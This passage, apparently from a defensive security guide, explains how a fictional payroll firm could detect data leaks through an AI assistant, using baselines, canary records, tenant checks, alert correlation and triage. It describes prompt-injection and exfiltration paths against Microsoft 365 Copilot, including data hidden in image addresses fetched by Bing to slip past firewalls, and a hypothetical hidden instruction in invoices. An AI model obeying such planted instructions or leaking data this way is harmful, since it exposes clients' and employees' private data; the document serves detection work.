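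A monitor could have detected several traces of this attack. The link was a Copilot search containing encoded HTML, which people don't type into a search box. Varonis recommends looking for such links. Copilot then searched the mailbox although the user had typed nothing, and its reply contained a Bing image address with a second web address inside it. But Bing's servers made the request that delivered the data to the outside server, so a customer's firewall would have recorded only a browser contacting Bing.

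One possible rule would raise an alert whenever an approved address contains another address. It should produce few false alarms if it covers only images in an assistant's replies, but many if it covers all web traffic, because translation pages and link checkers also put one address inside another. Varonis also advises reviewing the approved list for any domain that fetches addresses supplied by users. For Tarn, that may mean approving one image server instead of everything under a company's name.

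Microsoft's safeguard turned HTML in a reply into harmless plain text, but only after Copilot had finished writing. The browser requested the image while the reply was still arriving. An investigator who opened the conversation later would have seen the image address as text, and could reasonably have concluded that the browser never loaded it. Only a log of the browser's requests would have shown that the image had been requested.

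Microsoft's official advisory of 4 June, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), lists the flaw as not exploited and fully mitigated, with nothing for customers to do. It doesn't explain how Microsoft established that nobody had exploited the flaw, so a cautious customer might still search its older logs for links of the kind that Varonis describes. Microsoft rated the flaw critical but scored it only 6.5 out of 10, partly because the victim had to click.

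### Three more paths out of Copilot

*ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) reports that researchers at the security company Cato Networks found three more ways to get data out of Copilot, this time without the victim clicking on anything. The attack began with an email, which the victim didn't have to open, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Copilot only had to process the email while answering an ordinary request. The same team, then part of Aim Security, found EchoLeak in 2025.

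| Path | What a monitor might have seen | Patched (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Bing fetched an image whose address contained data | A reply with confidential text in an image address | 15 November |
| Microsoft's servers opened a link in a file that Copilot had saved | A new file containing a long link to an outside site | 11 November |
| Code in Copilot's sandbox contacted an outside server | Code that opened a network connection | 17 September |

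The saved file could leak data after the conversation had ended. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* explains that Copilot stored the file in the user's cloud storage, where Microsoft's background software later opened the link. A rule that covers only events during a conversation would miss this. To catch the leak, Tarn would have to record which conversation produced each file and check the file's links before any other software opens them. The researchers reproduced the leak with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files, so checking one format wouldn't be enough.

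The sandbox should have been the easiest path to monitor. Microsoft's documentation stated that the sandbox blocked outgoing traffic, so a single outside connection should have been enough for an alert. However, Microsoft runs the sandbox, and customers can't monitor its network themselves. At best, they could look for network commands in the code that Copilot ran, if their logs included that code.

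The researchers reported the three flaws between 29 July and 20 August, according to Punto Informatico. The path through Bing therefore stayed open for 87 to 109 days after Microsoft learnt of it. For most of the autumn, customers could not have written a rule for this flaw because nobody had told them about it. But they could have looked for private text in image addresses, because SearchLeak had used the same trick and was public by mid-June. Willison had counted about a dozen products with similar weaknesses a year earlier.

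Cato knew of no affected customers, and Infosecurity Magazine notes that the researchers didn't demonstrate the three paths running together. Cato sells network security, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but Microsoft patched all three flaws.

### Measuring unusual volume

Bulk sharing means that an account reads or shares far more data than it normally does. To detect it, Tarn needs a baseline, which is a record of normal behaviour. A useful baseline covers only one user, one data table and one hour of the day.

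Suppose that on the last eight working days, Priya's login read 90, 110, 130, 100, 150, 120, 140 and 120 rows of the salary table between 10:00 and 11:00. The mean *μ* is 120 rows. The standard deviation *σ*, which measures how far the counts typically lie from the mean, is 20. If her login reads *x* rows in that hour today, its deviation score is

*z* = (*x* − *μ*) / *σ*

For 300 rows, *z* = (300 − 120) / 20 = 9. With a threshold of 4, Tarn gets an alert when she reads more than 200 rows between 10:00 and 11:00.

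The formula doesn't work for hours when an account is normally idle. Priya never works at 03:00, so her mean and standard deviation for that hour are both zero, and the formula would require dividing by zero. Tarn can set a minimum standard deviation of, say, 10 rows, which would let her read 40 rows at 03:00 before an alert.

Detailed baselines also create more chances for false alarms. For 300 accounts, 50 tables and 24 hours, Tarn has 360,000 baselines to check each day. If every count followed a bell curve, a score above 4 would occur by chance about once in 32,000 checks, or 11 times a day. Most of these combinations are never active, which reduces the number of false alarms, but real workloads produce extreme counts more often than a bell curve would. At a payroll company, the end of every month looks like mass theft unless the software compares it with earlier month ends.

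An assistant makes the counting harder. If it reads the salary table through its own service account, the database log records everyone's reads under that account, and Tarn can't build a baseline for Priya until the assistant passes her identity with each query. Her baseline will also shift when she starts using the assistant. To find out which clients had failed pay runs, she might once have opened a dozen records, but the assistant reads 2,000 rows.

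Tarn should also count the records involved rather than the log lines. When the assistant creates a link that lets anyone open a folder, the log gains only one line, whether the folder contains one payslip or the salaries of all 60,000 people on Tarn's clients' payrolls.

### What a simulation found

Canale tested many detection methods on a simulated company, modelled on what Google has published about its systems, with a limit of ten false alarms a day. In some of the simulated thefts, an account read a whole database table or far more data than usual flowed between data centres, and the only sign was a large volume in a single log. No method caught any of these thefts within the limit. The existing baselines tracked other quantities, such as how often one service called another.

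Canale then added baselines for the rows that each account read from each table at each hour, and similar ones for the flows between data centres. These baselines found 29 of the 39 thefts without adding false alarms. Baselines that ignored the hour raised alerts on nightly backups and missed 12 of the 14 thefts between data centres.

The result of 29 out of 39 is a best case. Canale wrote the new baselines after seeing which thefts had escaped, so the result shows that a known gap can be closed, but not that the same baselines would catch other kinds of theft. The simulated employees also behaved much more alike than people in real records do, which probably makes unusual behaviour easier to spot. On another synthetic dataset, of about 1,000 office workers, a broader set of behaviour baselines found 89% of the insider attacks but raised 291 false alarms a day. When limited to ten false alarms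 a day, they found 53%.

### Backups and slow thefts

A nightly backup shows why the hour matters. Suppose Tarn's backup account reads all 60,000 salary rows at 02:00 every night and nothing at any other time. Over the whole day, it averages 2,500 rows an hour, with a standard deviation of about 12,000. The backup then scores 4.8, above the threshold, so the analysts get a false alarm every night. A thief who uses the same account to read 40,000 rows at 15:00 scores only 3.1 and goes unnoticed.

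With a separate baseline for each hour, the backup scores close to zero at 02:00. The theft at 15:00 scores 4,000, even with the minimum standard deviation of 10 rows. But if the backup starts an hour late, or the clocks change, it will trigger an alert at 03:00. And if someone changes the backup's destination to a server outside Tarn, the volume stays the same, so only a check on the destination can detect the change.

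A patient thief can also stay below the threshold. Suppose someone uses Priya's login to read 10 extra salary rows an hour, and that her mean and standard deviation are the same for every hour of an eight-hour day. Each hourly score rises by only half a point, but the extra rows accumulate. After *n* hours they total 10*n*, while the standard deviation of her total reading has grown only to 20√*n*, if her workload varies independently from hour to hour. The score for the total is therefore

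*z* = 10*n* / (20√*n*) = √*n* / 2

It reaches 4 after 64 hours, or eight working days, by which time the thief has taken 640 rows. More generally, a thief who takes *δ* extra rows an hour crosses a threshold of *k* after (*kσ*/*δ*)² hours and has *k*²*σ*²/*δ* rows by then. Halving the pace quadruples the time to an alert and doubles the number of stolen rows. At 5 rows an hour, the alert would come after 32 working days and 1,280 rows.

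So Tarn should score daily and monthly totals as well as hourly ones. The longer totals won't work quite as well as the formula suggests, because busy hours tend to come together. If the software keeps updating the baseline, the theft will gradually raise it and stop looking unusual. Comparing activity on Priya's login with activity on other support agents' logins helps, as long as the thief isn't using theirs too.

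### Permissions that are too broad

A leak can do harm even if it exposes only one file. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) describes a comedy sketch in which an employee asks Copilot to help her write her goals for the quarter. Copilot finds a restructuring plan and suggests that she prepare for her job to end in February. Michael Bargury of Zenity, a company that sells monitoring for AI agents, told Fortune that he had seen many real cases of agents revealing material information to employees who should not have had access, but he gave no figures.

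Copilot shows users only what they already have permission to view. But companies share sites with all their staff, create public links and leave old groups unreviewed for years. Microsoft calls oversharing one of the most common risks when a company introduces Copilot. Before assistants, the effort of searching protected many of these files. If every Tarn employee can open 200,000 files and it takes 30 seconds to check one, an employee would need about 1,700 hours to check them all. An assistant can search an index of the same files in seconds.

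This kind of leak triggers none of the alerts described so far. The employee reads one document, nothing leaves the company, and the permission check passes. Tarn could compare the people who can open a file with those who do. If all its staff can open a redundancy plan but only three people in human resources have done so in the past year, it's odd for the assistant to quote the plan to someone in marketing. Most files have few readers, however, so the rule would be usable only for files in sensitive folders or with sensitive labels.

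For the few folders where a single reading does serious harm, Tarn should correct the permissions before it works on alerts. An alert about the redundancy plan would arrive after the employee had read that she was losing her job, and no response could undo that. People Matters' *Microsoft Copilot could expose confidential layoff plans to employees* reports Bargury's view that keeping sensitive data out of an agent's reach is like a game of Whac-a-Mole. He advises companies to assume that agents will find the data, and to concentrate on detecting this and reacting fast, which is also what his company sells. His advice makes more sense for the other files, which are too numerous for anyone to review one by one.

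### Matching the requester's tenant to the data's tenant

Tarn's 240 clients share one assistant, so Tarn needs a rule that the requester's tenant must match the tenant of every record the assistant uses. A payroll clerk at Corbel has Corbel as their tenant. Priya may help any client, so her tenant is the client named on the support ticket.

One violation is enough for an alert. Volume alerts need a threshold because workloads vary harmlessly, but no Corbel clerk should ever see another firm's salaries. A single violation also suggests others, because the same code usually serves all the tenants. If a fault affects one request in 1,000, Tarn will send ten faulty replies a day, and a rule that waited for five violations would take about half a day to raise an alert.

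Some matches need explicit exceptions. Tax tables and help pages belong to no client, so Tarn can label them as shared. If an accountancy firm runs the payroll for six of Tarn's clients, its login needs a list of those six. If one of those clients changes accountants and nobody updates the list, the old firm can still retrieve that client's data without triggering an alert.

The rule works only if the data is labelled with the correct tenant. If the software bases the label on the folder, it will label another client's salaries as Corbel's when they are misfiled in Corbel's folder, and the check will pass. It's safer for the payroll system to attach the tenant label when it creates a record, so that the label stays with the data when someone moves it. For documents without such a label, Tarn can use exact matching to check whether the names in a reply belong to another client's employees.

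The alert rule should also work separately from the software that retrieves the data. If both use the same faulty function to look up who owns a record, both will get the same wrong answer.

### Canary records

A canary record is a fake record that nobody should retrieve. Tarn could create an imaginary 241st client, with employees whose names and account numbers occur nowhere else. No real user works for this client, so if one of the names appears in a reply, a search query or an outgoing email, the separation between tenants has failed. The alert rule is a simple text search and almost never raises a false alarm.

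Tarn could also plant one imaginary employee, a canary, in each real client's payroll. Corbel's clerks may see Corbel's canary when they list their staff, so the alert should go off only when it appears in someone else's conversation. This would catch the misfiled salaries that the tenant labels missed, provided the canary was among them, because the alert relies on the data itself.

Canaries are more likely to catch larger leaks. If each client has 250 employees and one canary, a leak of a single random record has a 0.4% chance of including a canary, and it would take about 174 such leaks to have an even chance of an alert. A leak of 100 random records from one client would have a 40% chance of including the canary, and a copy of the client's whole payroll would always include it. Canaries are therefore useful for detecting bulk leaks but are a poor substitute for checking the tenant on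 every request.

Canary records of imaginary employees can cause problems. Tarn must keep them out of the pay run, and the assistant may count them and tell Corbel that it has 251 employees when it has 250. Backup and indexing software will read the canaries every night, so Tarn should look for them in replies and outgoing traffic rather than raise an alert every time a program reads the table. A distinctive name works better as a canary than a long code, because the assistant is more likely to leave out a code when it summarises a record.

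### Shared caches

A cache stores recent results so that software doesn't have to produce them again. Suppose a clerk at one firm asks, "What was our total payroll in March?" and the assistant stores the answer under the text of the question. If a clerk at Corbel then asks the same question, the assistant finds a match and replies with the first firm's total. Some caches also match similar questions, which makes such mix-ups more likely.

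A tenant check on retrieved documents won't detect this leak, because the assistant took a finished answer from the cache and retrieved no documents. Tarn can prevent the leak by storing the tenant with every answer and including it in the cache key. As a second check, it can compare the stored answer's tenant with the requester's just before sending the reply.

Cancelled requests, by contrast, caused the best-known cache fault at an AI company. On 20 March 2023, ChatGPT users found the titles of other people's conversations in their own chat histories and posted screenshots online. OpenAI took the service offline and explained the fault four days later in *March 20 ChatGPT outage*. Its servers used shared connections to a cache. If a server cancelled a request after sending it but before reading the answer, the answer stayed in the connection, and the next user's request could pick it up.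 A change OpenAI made early on 20 March had sharply increased the number of cancelled requests.

OpenAI found that the fault might also have exposed the payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period. These details included names, email and payment addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of cards. For the chat titles, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said only that a small percentage of users were affected. OpenAI later added a check that data from the cache belonged to the user who had requested it. If such a check had triggered an alert, it could have revealed the fault at the first mismatch, before anyone posted a screenshot. In most cases the stray answer was of the wrong type and caused a server error, so a sudden rise in errors after a software change can also be a sign of a leak.

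Asana, which makes project management software, had a fault closer to Tarn's situation. On 1 May 2025 it launched a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect AI assistants to other software. The server let customers' assistants read their tasks, comments and files. Asana told customers that on 4 June it had identified a bug that could have exposed their data to users of the server in other organisations. It took the server offline until 17 June and said about 1,000 customers were affected.

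The cause was a bug in Asana's own code, not an attack. Asana's notice described data that the bug could have exposed, so the 1,000 customers may include many whose data nobody else saw. Asana noticed the bug itself, but more than a month after the launch. A rule that compared the tenants on every request could have raised an alert the first time the server returned one organisation's data to another.

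## Grouping alerts into cases

One leak can trigger several of these rules. If the assistant quotes a working token to Priya and also puts it in an image address, Tarn gets one alert from the text scanner and another from the rule on outside requests. An analyst who sees only one of these alerts will misjudge the leak. Software and analysts group Tarn's 40 daily alerts into about 25 cases, and they can err by joining too many alerts or too few.

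### Duplicates, correlation and suppression

A duplicate alert reports the same finding again. For example, the scanner may check a reply while it streams and again when it is complete, and report the same token both times. Tarn can safely merge the two alerts if it keeps a count and the times of the first and last, because fifty repeats in an hour may mean that someone is trying hard to extract the token.

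The choice is less clear when the assistant quotes the token to Priya at 10:42 and to her colleague Omar at 15:30. The rule and the token are the same, but Omar now has the token too, so the analysts also need to contact him. Tarn should treat an alert as a duplicate only if the rule, the data and the recipient all match.

Correlation groups different alerts that have the same cause, such as an alert for the token in the reply and another for the token in the image address. Each alert adds information, so the analyst needs to see both. Software can find duplicate alerts by comparing fields, but correlation is a guess about causes and can be wrong.

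Suppression hides alerts by rule, usually because earlier ones were harmless. Tarn might hide the alert about its backup account reading 60,000 salary rows at 02:00. A narrow rule names the account, the hour, the table and the destination, and has an expiry date. A blanket rule that hides every volume alert between 02:00 and 03:00 would also hide the alert if someone stole data during that hour. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, list blanket suppression among the habits of overloaded analysts and warn that skilled attackers can exploit the resulting blind spots.

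The workflow that Ndichu and colleagues describe filters alerts before correlating them, so an alert that the filter removes can't support any case later. Tarn can avoid this by keeping suppressed alerts out of the analysts' queue but still letting the correlation software read them.

### One leak, seven keys

Software correlates alerts by looking for a value they share, called a key. CoSAI recommends using session and trace identifiers to work out how far an incident extends. Other possible keys are the user, the assistant's machine account (its agent identity), the leaked secret, the destination, the tenant and the time.

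Suppose an outsider sends several invoices that contain a hidden instruction to find passwords or bank details and put them in the address of an image on the outsider's site. The assistant obeys in four conversations. It uses one machine account for Tarn's staff and another for the clients' payroll clerks. One of the stolen items is a token for the payroll database, which the outsider uses that night from a different server. Tarn gets seven alerts:

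| Alert | Time | Finding | Session | User | Agent account | Destination | Tenant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mon 10:42 | Token in a reply | A | Priya | Staff | – | Corbel |
| 2 | Mon 10:42 | Token in an image address | A | Priya | Staff | Outsider's site | Corbel |
| 3 | Mon 10:50 | Home address in a reply | A | Priya | Staff | – | Corbel |
| 4 | Mon 13:15 | Token in an image address | B | Priya | Staff | Outsider's site | Dunmore |
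| 5 | Mon 15:30 | Token in an image address | C | Omar | Staff | Outsider's site | Dunmore |
| 6 | Mon 16:20 | Bank details in an image address | D | Marta | Clients | Outsider's site | Corbel |
| 7 | Tue 02:15 | Token used to read salaries | – | – | – | Unknown server | Dunmore |

Alert 3 is harmless, because Priya needed the address for a letter. The other six belong together. Here are the cases that each key would produce if an alert with no value for the key became a case of its own:

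| Key | Cases | Number of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Session | 1+2+3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 5 |
| User | 1+2+3+4, 5, 6, 7 | 4 |
| Agent account | 1+2+3+4+5, 6, 7 | 3 |
| Leaked secret | 1+2+4+5+7, 3, 6 | 3 |
| Destination | 2+4+5+6, 1, 3, 7 | 4 |
| Tenant | 1+2+3+6, 4+5+7 | 2 |
| One hour from the first alert | 1+2+3, 4, 5+6, 7 | 4 |

No single key groups these alerts correctly. Grouping by session is too narrow because the attack worked in several conversations. Grouping by agent account is far too broad because on an ordinary day it would put nearly every alert about staff use into one case. Grouping by tenant splits the attack in two, but Tarn needs to record the tenant anyway because Corbel and Dunmore will each want to know what happened to their own data.

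Grouping alerts by the leaked secret works best here because it connects Monday's image addresses to Tuesday's theft, even though the two share no user, session or destination. To do this, Tarn needs the keyed hash of the token in the alerts and a database log that records which token opened each connection. But grouping by the secret leaves out the stolen bank details, which only the destination connects to the rest.

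Tarn gets exactly the right case if it joins alerts that share a secret or an outside destination. The token links alerts 1, 2, 4, 5 and 7, and the outsider's site links alert 6 to alert 2. Alert 3 shares neither with the other alerts, so it is not part of the case.

Chaining alerts like this works only if the values that link them are rare. If the outsider had sent the data through Bing, as in the SearchLeak attack, the destination would have linked the theft to every harmless alert about a Bing search. To avoid this, Tarn could link alerts by destination only when, say, fewer than five users have contacted that destination in the past month.

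Time alone is a weak key for grouping alerts. If 40 alerts arrive over eight working hours, an average hour contains five, and most of them are unrelated. Time works better as a limit on other keys. *A Graph-Based Approach to Alert Contextualisation in Security Operations Centres* (2025) describes an experiment in which grouping alerts by chosen properties with time cut-offs mixed unrelated alerts less often than grouping by time alone. However, each group was meant to cover one step of an attack, so Tarn might still get separate groups for the stolen token and its later use.

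The right time limit depends on the grouping key. A session ends within hours, but a leaked token stays dangerous until someone revokes it. Tarn also has to choose whether the limit runs from the first alert or the latest one. If it runs for 24 hours from the latest alert, a harmless alert that recurs every 20 hours will keep the case open indefinitely, and unrelated alerts will collect in it.

Grouping alerts into cases depends on logs that identify people and accounts consistently. Canale tested what happens when software can't match a device to its owner. A person's laptop and login then count as two entities, each with half the evidence. In the simulation, false alarms rose from 31 to 51 a day, while the share of attacks found barely changed.

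### Adding up weak signals

Keys determine which alerts belong together, but not whether several weak ones add up to something worth an analyst's time. Risk fusion addresses that by keeping a running score for each entity, such as a person, a device or a token. In Canale's version, the score *r* starts at 0, and each new signal with weight *w* changes it to

*r* = 1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *w*)

where the *r* on the right is the old score. Each signal closes a fraction *w* of the remaining gap between the score and 1. The score therefore never exceeds 1, and the order of simultaneous signals makes no difference.

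The weight depends on how often the rule fires:

*w* = *s* / (1 + *f*/10)

Here *s* is the signal's own score, between 0 and 1, and *f* is the number of times its rule fires a day. Suppose three signals about Priya's login arrive together:

| Signal | *s* | *f* | *w* | *r* afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private text in a long web address | 0.9 | 20 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| Unusual number of salary rows | 0.8 | 10 | 0.4 | 0.58 |
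| Image from a new site | 0.6 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.79 |

The signal with the highest individual score gets the lowest weight because its rule fires 20 times a day. If it fired 90 times a day, its weight would be only 0.09. Lowering the weight is milder than suppressing the signal, which can still contribute to a case when enough other evidence supports the same conclusion.

An entity triggers an alert when its risk reaches 0.7 and either two distinct signals support it or one signal has a weight of at least 0.5. Priya's login meets both conditions. After that alert, it does not trigger another for six hours.

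Risk also halves every six hours. Without new signals, 0.79 falls to about 0.40 after six hours and 0.20 after twelve. If the same three signals arrive six hours apart, the risk starts at 0.30, falls to 0.15, rises to 0.49, falls to 0.245 and then rises to 0.62, which is too low for an alert.

A longer memory would catch this slower sequence, but it would also accumulate unusual but harmless events. When Canale lengthened the half-life from one hour to 24, false alarms rose from 9.7 to 120 a day. With false alarms limited to ten a day, the share of attacks found fell from 56% to 33%. The daily and monthly totals are better suited to catching slow thefts.

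### One fact counted three times

The formula has a flaw that matters a great deal for assistants, because one string can pass through several monitored places. Suppose the scanner finds a token in a reply, another rule finds it in an image address in the same reply, and a third finds that address in the web proxy's log. If each alert weighs 0.5, the risk is

1 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.875

If the token is a sample from public documentation, all three alerts are false for the same reason, so together they look like stronger evidence than they are. The proxy log also shows that the browser requested the image, which matters if the token is real but doesn't help determine whether it is.

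Multiplying the terms (1 − *w*) is valid only if the signals' errors are independent. The requirement for two distinct signals doesn't guarantee this, since different rules can report the same string. In this example the requirement doesn't apply, because a single signal with a weight of 0.5 satisfies the alternative condition. The risk passes the threshold at the second alert, when it reaches 0.75.

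Tarn can reduce double counting by grouping alerts about the same fact before it adds up the risk. For example, if three alerts share a request's trace identifier and a hash of the token, Tarn counts only the largest weight. If that weight is 0.5, the risk stays at 0.5. All three alerts remain in the case for the analyst to read.

Canale tried a related remedy, requiring agreement between independent detectors instead of between rules. In a version of the system with a weaker discount for frequent rules, this cut false alarms from 290 to 78 a day but lowered the share of attacks found from 62% to 58%. The stronger discount in the formula above did better, with 30 false alarms a day and 62% of attacks found. Tarn could use both, but the discount alone wouldn't fix the token example, because all three rules might fire rarely.

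Even without double counting, a risk score of 0.79 doesn't mean a 79% chance of an attack. Canale checked the scores with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and what happened, where 0 is perfect. This kind of fusion scored 0.24, while answering "50%" to every alert would score 0.25. The risk score is useful for comparing cases but shouldn't be reported as a probability.

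### Spreading risk to linked entities

An attack may leave one weak signal on each of several entities, so none of them reaches the alert threshold. To catch such attacks, Canale built a graph that links entities that occur together in events, such as a person and their laptop. A signal about one entity also adds 40% of its weight to each neighbour. An entity can trigger an alert only if at least one signal concerns it directly.

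Suppose Tarn has one signal about Priya's login, one about the leaked token and one about the database account that the token opens, each with a weight of 0.6. The token is linked to both the login and the account, but these aren't linked to each other. Without the graph, all three entities stay at 0.6 and nothing happens. With it, the token gets an extra 0.24 from each neighbour. Combined by the same formula, its risk is

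1 − 0.4 × 0.76 × 0.76 = 0.77

This is enough for an alert. The login and the database account each have only one neighbour, so their risk is 1 − 0.4 × 0.76 = 0.696, just below the threshold.

Entities with many neighbours would spread suspicion to everybody, so those with more than 150 don't pass any on. At Tarn, this rule would exclude the assistant's service account, since all the staff use it. The exclusion prevents one user's odd request from raising everyone else's risk. But if the database log records only the service account, it also breaks the link between Priya and the rows the assistant read for her. This is another reason to send the user's identity with each query.

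The graph helped most with attacks that left traces in more than one layer of systems, such as staff logins and production servers. Canale compared detection with and without the spreading, using the same attacks, signals and limit of ten false alarms a day. Across 121 multi-layer attacks, the spreading raised recall from 0.62 to 0.81, or about 23 more attacks. Across 238 single-layer attacks, recall rose only from 0.63 to 0.66.

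These results come from a simulation in which every system logged its events and the logs contained all the identifiers needed to link them. Few companies have logs this complete. Ndichu and colleagues found that the representative studies of correlation in general also rely overwhelmingly on public benchmarks or simulations. Tarn can't expect the same gain, but the result is a good reason for it to link its logs and measure the effect.

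Spreading risk also created more work for analysts. Canale counted all alerts on one entity within 24 hours as one dossier for an analyst to open. The recommended system, which used the graph, detected more attacks than fusion without a graph, but it produced 4.3 dossiers per detected attack instead of 2.2 because several linked entities triggered alerts. Merging the dossiers of linked entities should help, as Canale suggests, but the study did not build or test this.

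### Too much grouping and too little

If Tarn groups too few alerts together, the six alerts from the invoice attack may go to different analysts. One revokes the token and closes the case as an accident. Another blocks the outsider's site. A third sees an odd database read at 02:15 and doesn't know that the token had leaked the day before. If each alert takes 15 minutes to investigate, the analysts spend 90 minutes in total and still don't find the invoices.

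Grouping too many alerts together saves work until it hides a new leak. Suppose Tarn has dealt with the invoices, and Monday's case is open only because an engineer still has to clean up the note that contained the token. On Thursday a different flaw sends another client's bank details to the same site. The software adds the alert to Monday's case, which nobody is watching. If the leak exposes ten records an hour and an analyst would have stopped it within an hour, a two-day delay exposes 480 records instead of ten.

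Some rough arithmetic shows how lopsided these costs are. Suppose it takes ten minutes to check an alert separately, and overlooking a new leak adds 40 hours of work. If *p* is the probability that an alert matching an old case is really a new leak, a separate check is worthwhile when

2,400 × *p* > 10 × (1 − *p*)

This holds whenever *p* is above about 0.4%, or one in 240. At Tarn, about 15 alerts a day join a case that another alert has opened, and checking all of them would take two and a half hours. Five analysts can manage that, but a team with 1,500 such alerts a day can't check them all.

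A busy team can add an alert to an existing case, as long as the software notifies someone when the alert contains anything new. Most of the danger comes from adding alerts without notifying anyone. A repeat alert about the same token, user and site can wait, but a new secret, destination or tenant should move the case back to the top of the queue. So should any alert that arrives after an analyst has marked the leak as contained.

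The fusion system's six-hour quiet period carries a similar risk. If Priya's login triggers an alert at 10:42, an unrelated leak through her login at 13:15 can't trigger another alert until 16:42. Tarn could end the quiet period early whenever a signal involves a new secret or destination.

### When to split a case

An analyst should split a case when its alerts turn out to have different causes. To check, the analyst can ask whether removing the cause of one alert would have prevented the others. Without the invoices, the assistant would not have sent the token or the bank details to the outsider's site, and nobody could have used the token that night. The home address would still have appeared in Priya's reply, so the analyst should remove alert 3 if the software has put it in the case.

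Analysts often don't know the cause at first, and it's easy to assume that alerts with the same destination have the same cause. They can group the alerts provisionally, then check whether containment stops them. If Tarn quarantines every known copy of the invoice at noon and the assistant contacts the outsider's site again at 14:00, either a copy survived or something else is responsible. The new alert should get its own case, linked to the old one, until someone finds out which.

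Alerts that involve different tenants can still belong in one case. Corbel and Dunmore need separate notices about their own data, but investigating the same invoices separately for each would duplicate work. Tarn can keep one technical case and attach a separate record for each client, so that one client's details stay out of the other's notice.

When analysts split a case, they should copy any shared evidence into both parts and record the time of each part's first alert. Otherwise, a leak that began on Thursday could lose the conversation that explains it, or keep the original case's Monday start time, which would distort the response-time averages.

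## Ranking alerts and deciding which to close

Grouping leaves Tarn with about 25 cases a day. Its analysts still have to decide which to open first and which to close without further work, a step security teams call triage. The same reasoning applies to single alerts, which make simpler examples.

### Severity, confidence, urgency and priority

Severity is the amount of harm involved if an alert is real. Confidence is the chance that it is real. Urgency is how much worse things will get if nobody acts soon, which depends mostly on whether data is still escaping. Priority is the order in which analysts take up alerts, and it should follow from the other three.

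Products don't always use the words this way. In a demonstration of its triage software, Microsoft showed an alert with "low" severity at the top of the queue. That severity was preset in the DLP rule. The possible harm was high, because a user had downgraded the labels on 18 highly sensitive files and shared them despite a warning.

The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises organisations that use language models to judge severity by impact: whether anyone accessed or shared sensitive data, whether the assistant changed records or permissions, and whether the system is down or running up costs. The centre also asks whether the incident is ongoing, and Tarn should record that answer separately. If the assistant emails one client's whole payroll to another, the harm is great but most of it has already happened. A leak of one bank account number an hour has done little harm so far, and an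 analyst can still prevent most of the harm it would do.

### Ranking four alerts

Suppose four alerts arrive at Tarn together. Multiplying the harm by the chance that the alert is real gives the expected harm:

| Alert | Harm if real | Chance it is real | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private text in an image address on an unfamiliar site | £100,000 | 30% | £30,000 |
| Working token in a reply to an employee | £20,000 | 95% | £19,000 |
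| Unusual number of salary rows read through Priya's login | £600,000 | 2% | £12,000 |
| Home address in a reply to a client's clerk | £2,000 | 10% | £200 |

The salary rows would come first if Tarn ranked the alerts by severity alone and last if it ranked them by confidence alone.

The 2% estimate for the salary rows is uncertain. If it comes from 50 earlier alerts, one of which was real, a standard 95% interval for the true rate runs from 0.05% to about 11%. The expected harm could then be between £300 and £64,000, so the salary rows could rank first or third.

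A common correction for small samples is to add one extra real alert and one extra false alert to the record. The estimate becomes 2 out of 52, or 3.8%, and the expected harm rises to £23,000, which moves the salary rows above the token. If the 30% for the image address is based on 300 earlier alerts, the same correction hardly changes it. An alert from a new rule with a very high possible harm should therefore rank higher than its short record suggests.

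A quick check may help more than a better formula. An analyst could find out in two minutes whether Priya was running a month-end report. If she was, the alert moves to the bottom of the list. If she wasn't, the chance of a real theft might be 20%, which would make the expected harm £120,000 and move the alert to the top.

Expected harm also ignores urgency. To include it, Tarn can estimate how much harm each hour of delay would add:

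| Alert | Extra harm per hour if real | Expected extra harm per hour | Time to deal with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image address | £25,000 | £7,500 | 60 minutes |
| Token | £1,000 | £950 | 5 minutes |
| Salary rows | £2,000 | £77 | 30 minutes |
| Home address | £0 | £0 | 10 minutes |

The salary rows drop back to third because the reading has stopped, and a thief would already have the data. If only one analyst is free, the token should now come first. Revoking it delays work on the image address by five minutes, at an expected cost of £625. Starting with the image address would delay the token by an hour, at an expected cost of £950. The general rule is to divide each alert's expected extra harm per hour of delay by the time needed to handle it, and start with the highest result.

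Nobody can estimate these amounts precisely. Tarn could use four severity bands, each ten times as harmful as the one below, and still rank the alerts in nearly the same order.

### Alerts that should skip the score

A proven tenant mismatch can get too low a score. Suppose a clerk at Corbel has seen one salary from another firm. The alert is certainly real, but the harm from one salary might be £500, so it would rank far below the token. That £500 covers only one reply, and nobody can estimate the full harm until someone has checked the other clients. The alert should therefore go straight to an analyst.

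Tarn could treat a canary record in an outgoing email the same way, or an external connection from a sandbox that should have none. These alerts are almost never false, and a single one may reveal a much larger fault. Canale included a similar fast path for rare, severe signals, which raised the share of attacks found by up to 1.9 percentage points.

The list of rules that skip scoring has to stay short. If every team at Tarn adds a rule, alerts on the fast path will have to wait in a queue too, so a rule that starts raising false alarms should go back to normal scoring. Skipping the score only determines who looks at an alert first, and an analyst may still need approval to switch the assistant off.

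### Alert fatigue and the alert budget

People who read false alarms all day can develop alert fatigue, becoming slower and less careful and sometimes closing alerts without reading them. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which false-positive rates approached 99%, and industry reports that put them at 40% to 45%. The gap may come partly from how people count alerts such as the one about the home address, where the rule correctly found an address but nothing had leaked.

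Microsoft reports that organisations face an average of 66 data security alerts a day and review 63% of them. Microsoft published these figures to promote its triage software, but if they are right, about 24 alerts a day go unreviewed.

An alert budget is the number of false alarms that the analysts have time to read each day. If Tarn's five analysts each have two hours a day for triage and an alert takes 15 minutes, they can read 40 alerts a day. If they keep a quarter of that time for alerts that turn out to be real, the budget is 30 false alarms a day.

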